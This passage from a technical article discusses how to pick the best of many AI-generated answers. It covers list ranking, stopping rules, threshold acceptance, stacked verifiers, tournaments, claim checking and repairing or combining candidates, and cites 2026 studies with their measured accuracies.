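Ranking 30 items in this way takes about 30 calls instead of one, and the model reads 465 items in total. The method helps little with best-of-n, which needs only one winner, because the model makes its first choice from the full list and removing items affects only the later choices. It is better suited to making a shortlist.

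Bito and colleagues also combined rankings from three random orders of the list. With 30 films, this raised the agreement between repeated runs from 0.51 to 0.68. Consistency between the rankings of a list and its reverse hardly changed, at 0.48. This is puzzling, because the starting order shouldn't matter once a list is shuffled at random. The researchers may have measured that figure before combining the rankings.

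### Stopping before the scores mislead

When a judge's highest scores are misleading, a different way of choosing answers can help, even with the same judge. In the earlier example, about 60% of answers with scores in the upper half were correct, but only 10% of those in the top 1% were. The next table compares several ways of using those scores.

| Rule | Average number of candidates | Correct |
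|---|---|---|
| Highest score of 6 | 6 | 56% |
| Highest score of 256 | 256 | 14% |
| Random choice from the top tenth of 256 | 256 | 55% |
| First candidate in the upper half of the scores | 2 | 59% |

Stopping at six candidates avoids most of the decline and takes less computation than drawing 256. But the developer has to find the best number from examples with known answers, and it can change with the task, the model and the judge. Choosing slightly the wrong number does little harm when the curve is nearly flat around its peak, as it was in the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their reward models.

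Accepting the first candidate above a threshold works better here because only 2% of the acceptable answers fall in the misleading top 1%. That share stays the same as more candidates are drawn, whereas choosing the highest score picks from the top 1% increasingly often. But a threshold ignores differences between acceptable answers, which loses much of the possible gain if the highest scores are reliable. For the selector with a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the highest-scoring of 256 candidates is about 1.41 standard deviations better than average, while a random choice from the top tenth is only about 0.88 better.

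Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to test a rule that stops at the first candidate scoring above a threshold. A second model, trained to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer, scored each candidate by how probable its reasoning was, given its final answer. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the rule gave 96.2% accuracy with about four candidates on average, while picking the highest-scoring of 32 gave 96.9%. On grade-school maths problems, the accuracies were 75.2% and 76.5% respectively.

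These results cover only problems where the model's 32 answers included both right and wrong ones. When every answer is wrong, a threshold rule keeps drawing until it accepts a wrong answer or reaches its limit, so the average number of draws could be higher in ordinary use. The scorer did worse than a majority vote on maths problems where most of the answers were right (92.7% compared with 99.7%). Korman found that its main advantage was on problems where correct answers were in the minority.

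### Stricter acceptance

Requiring an answer to pass two tests instead of one can reduce a pass/fail verifier's false positives. In the earlier example, where the model was right 30% of the time and the verifier misjudged 10% of answers, accepted answers were correct 79% of the time. If a second test makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, only 1% of wrong answers pass both, and accepted answers are correct 97% of the time.

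The second test also rejects some correct answers, so it helps only when there are enough candidates. With two candidates, it lowers the chance of submitting a correct answer from 45% to 43%. With four, it raises the chance from 64% to 66%, and with sixteen, from 79% to 96%. The benefit is greatest on hard problems. If the model is right only 3% of the time, the second test raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 22% to about 71%.

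A second test helps only if it rejects some of the wrong answers that the first accepts. Suppose three judges all accept the same 10% of wrong answers, but each independently rejects 10% of correct ones. Requiring all three to accept an answer removes more correct answers but no more wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 79% with one judge to 76% with three. A majority vote of judges can fail for a similar reason, as Iyengar's condition shows. A unit test and a judge model will probably work better together than two judge models with similar training.

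### Spending more on the finalists

Extra checks are often most useful late in the selection. In the knockout among sixteen candidates, deciding the final by a majority of three comparisons instead of one adds two comparisons and raises the best candidate's chance of winning from 41% to 46%. Doing the same in the first round brings the same improvement but adds sixteen comparisons. Finalists also tend to be closer in quality than random pairs, so they need more careful judgement, although choosing the slightly worse one usually makes little difference.

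*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) describes a "pivot" tournament that also concentrates comparisons on the leaders. Each candidate first faces two others. The top k then become pivots, and the judge compares each pivot with every other candidate. This takes n + k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons for n candidates. With sixteen candidates and two pivots, the total is 45, compared with 120 for a full round robin. The best candidate can still win if it does poorly in the first round and isn't chosen as a pivot, because it then faces both pivots.

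Checking whole answers can waste effort when the finalists differ on only a few points. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a system check individual claims in sixteen answers to questions about medical images. One check can count for some answers and against others. If two answers name different organs for the same scan, for example, checking the organ helps choose between them, but checking a finding that both mention does not. In an ideal case where 64 answers cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks identify the right answer, while checking whole answers one at a time takes about 60 checks to find it with 95% probability.

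The real gains were much smaller. Across four sets of questions, the method was only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most common answer. On one set, even that advantage was within sampling error, and choosing the claims to check at random did worse than making no checks. Zhang and colleagues estimated how well each kind of check separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is uninformative. When a model checked individual claims by looking at the image, the estimates ranged from 0.50 to 0.54, so choosing the most relevant claim to check couldn't help much.

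On the hardest set, the most common answer was wrong for 1,333 of 2,000 questions. For 706 of those, none of the sixteen answers was correct, so checking could not have found a correct one.

### Repairing or combining candidates

When no candidate is good enough, a system has to produce a new one. Tomihari and Ichikawa had a judge model check each candidate against a list of requirements and record possible faults. If every candidate scored poorly or too many points remained unclear, the model wrote repaired versions of the winner and the runner-up, and a third solution with a new approach. The system discarded invalid or duplicate answers and programs that failed the public tests, then chose again among the new candidates and the original winner.

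Repair was compared with a judge that only ranked the original candidates, using two models and eight benchmarks. It was more accurate in 9 of the 16 comparisons, equal in 4 and less accurate in 3. Most gains were around one percentage point or less. The largest, 4 points on GPQA Diamond, was a difference of eight questions.

Repair helped most clearly on programming problems for which all five original answers were wrong. It solved 18 of 117 such problems with Gemma 4 31B and 7 of 215 with Qwen3-32B. However, the Gemma system also returned a wrong program for 18 problems that at least one original candidate had solved. It therefore solved 938 problems in total, the same number a perfect selector would have solved without repair.

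Repair requires up to three more answers and another round of judging. Tomihari and Ichikawa did not compare repair with drawing three more ordinary samples, so their results don't show how much the judge's criticism contributed. The same model also wrote, checked and repaired the answers, so a misunderstanding could go uncorrected through all three steps.

A model can also combine sections from several candidates into a new answer. This can help when the candidates are right about different things. But the sections may contradict each other, and nobody has checked the combined answer, so it needs its own test.

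Numerical answers are easier to combine, because a system can average them without deciding which one is best. If sixteen estimates have independent errors, the typical error of their average is a quarter of that of a single estimate. If all the estimates share half of their error variance, the figure is about 73%, and adding more estimates can never bring it below about 71%.
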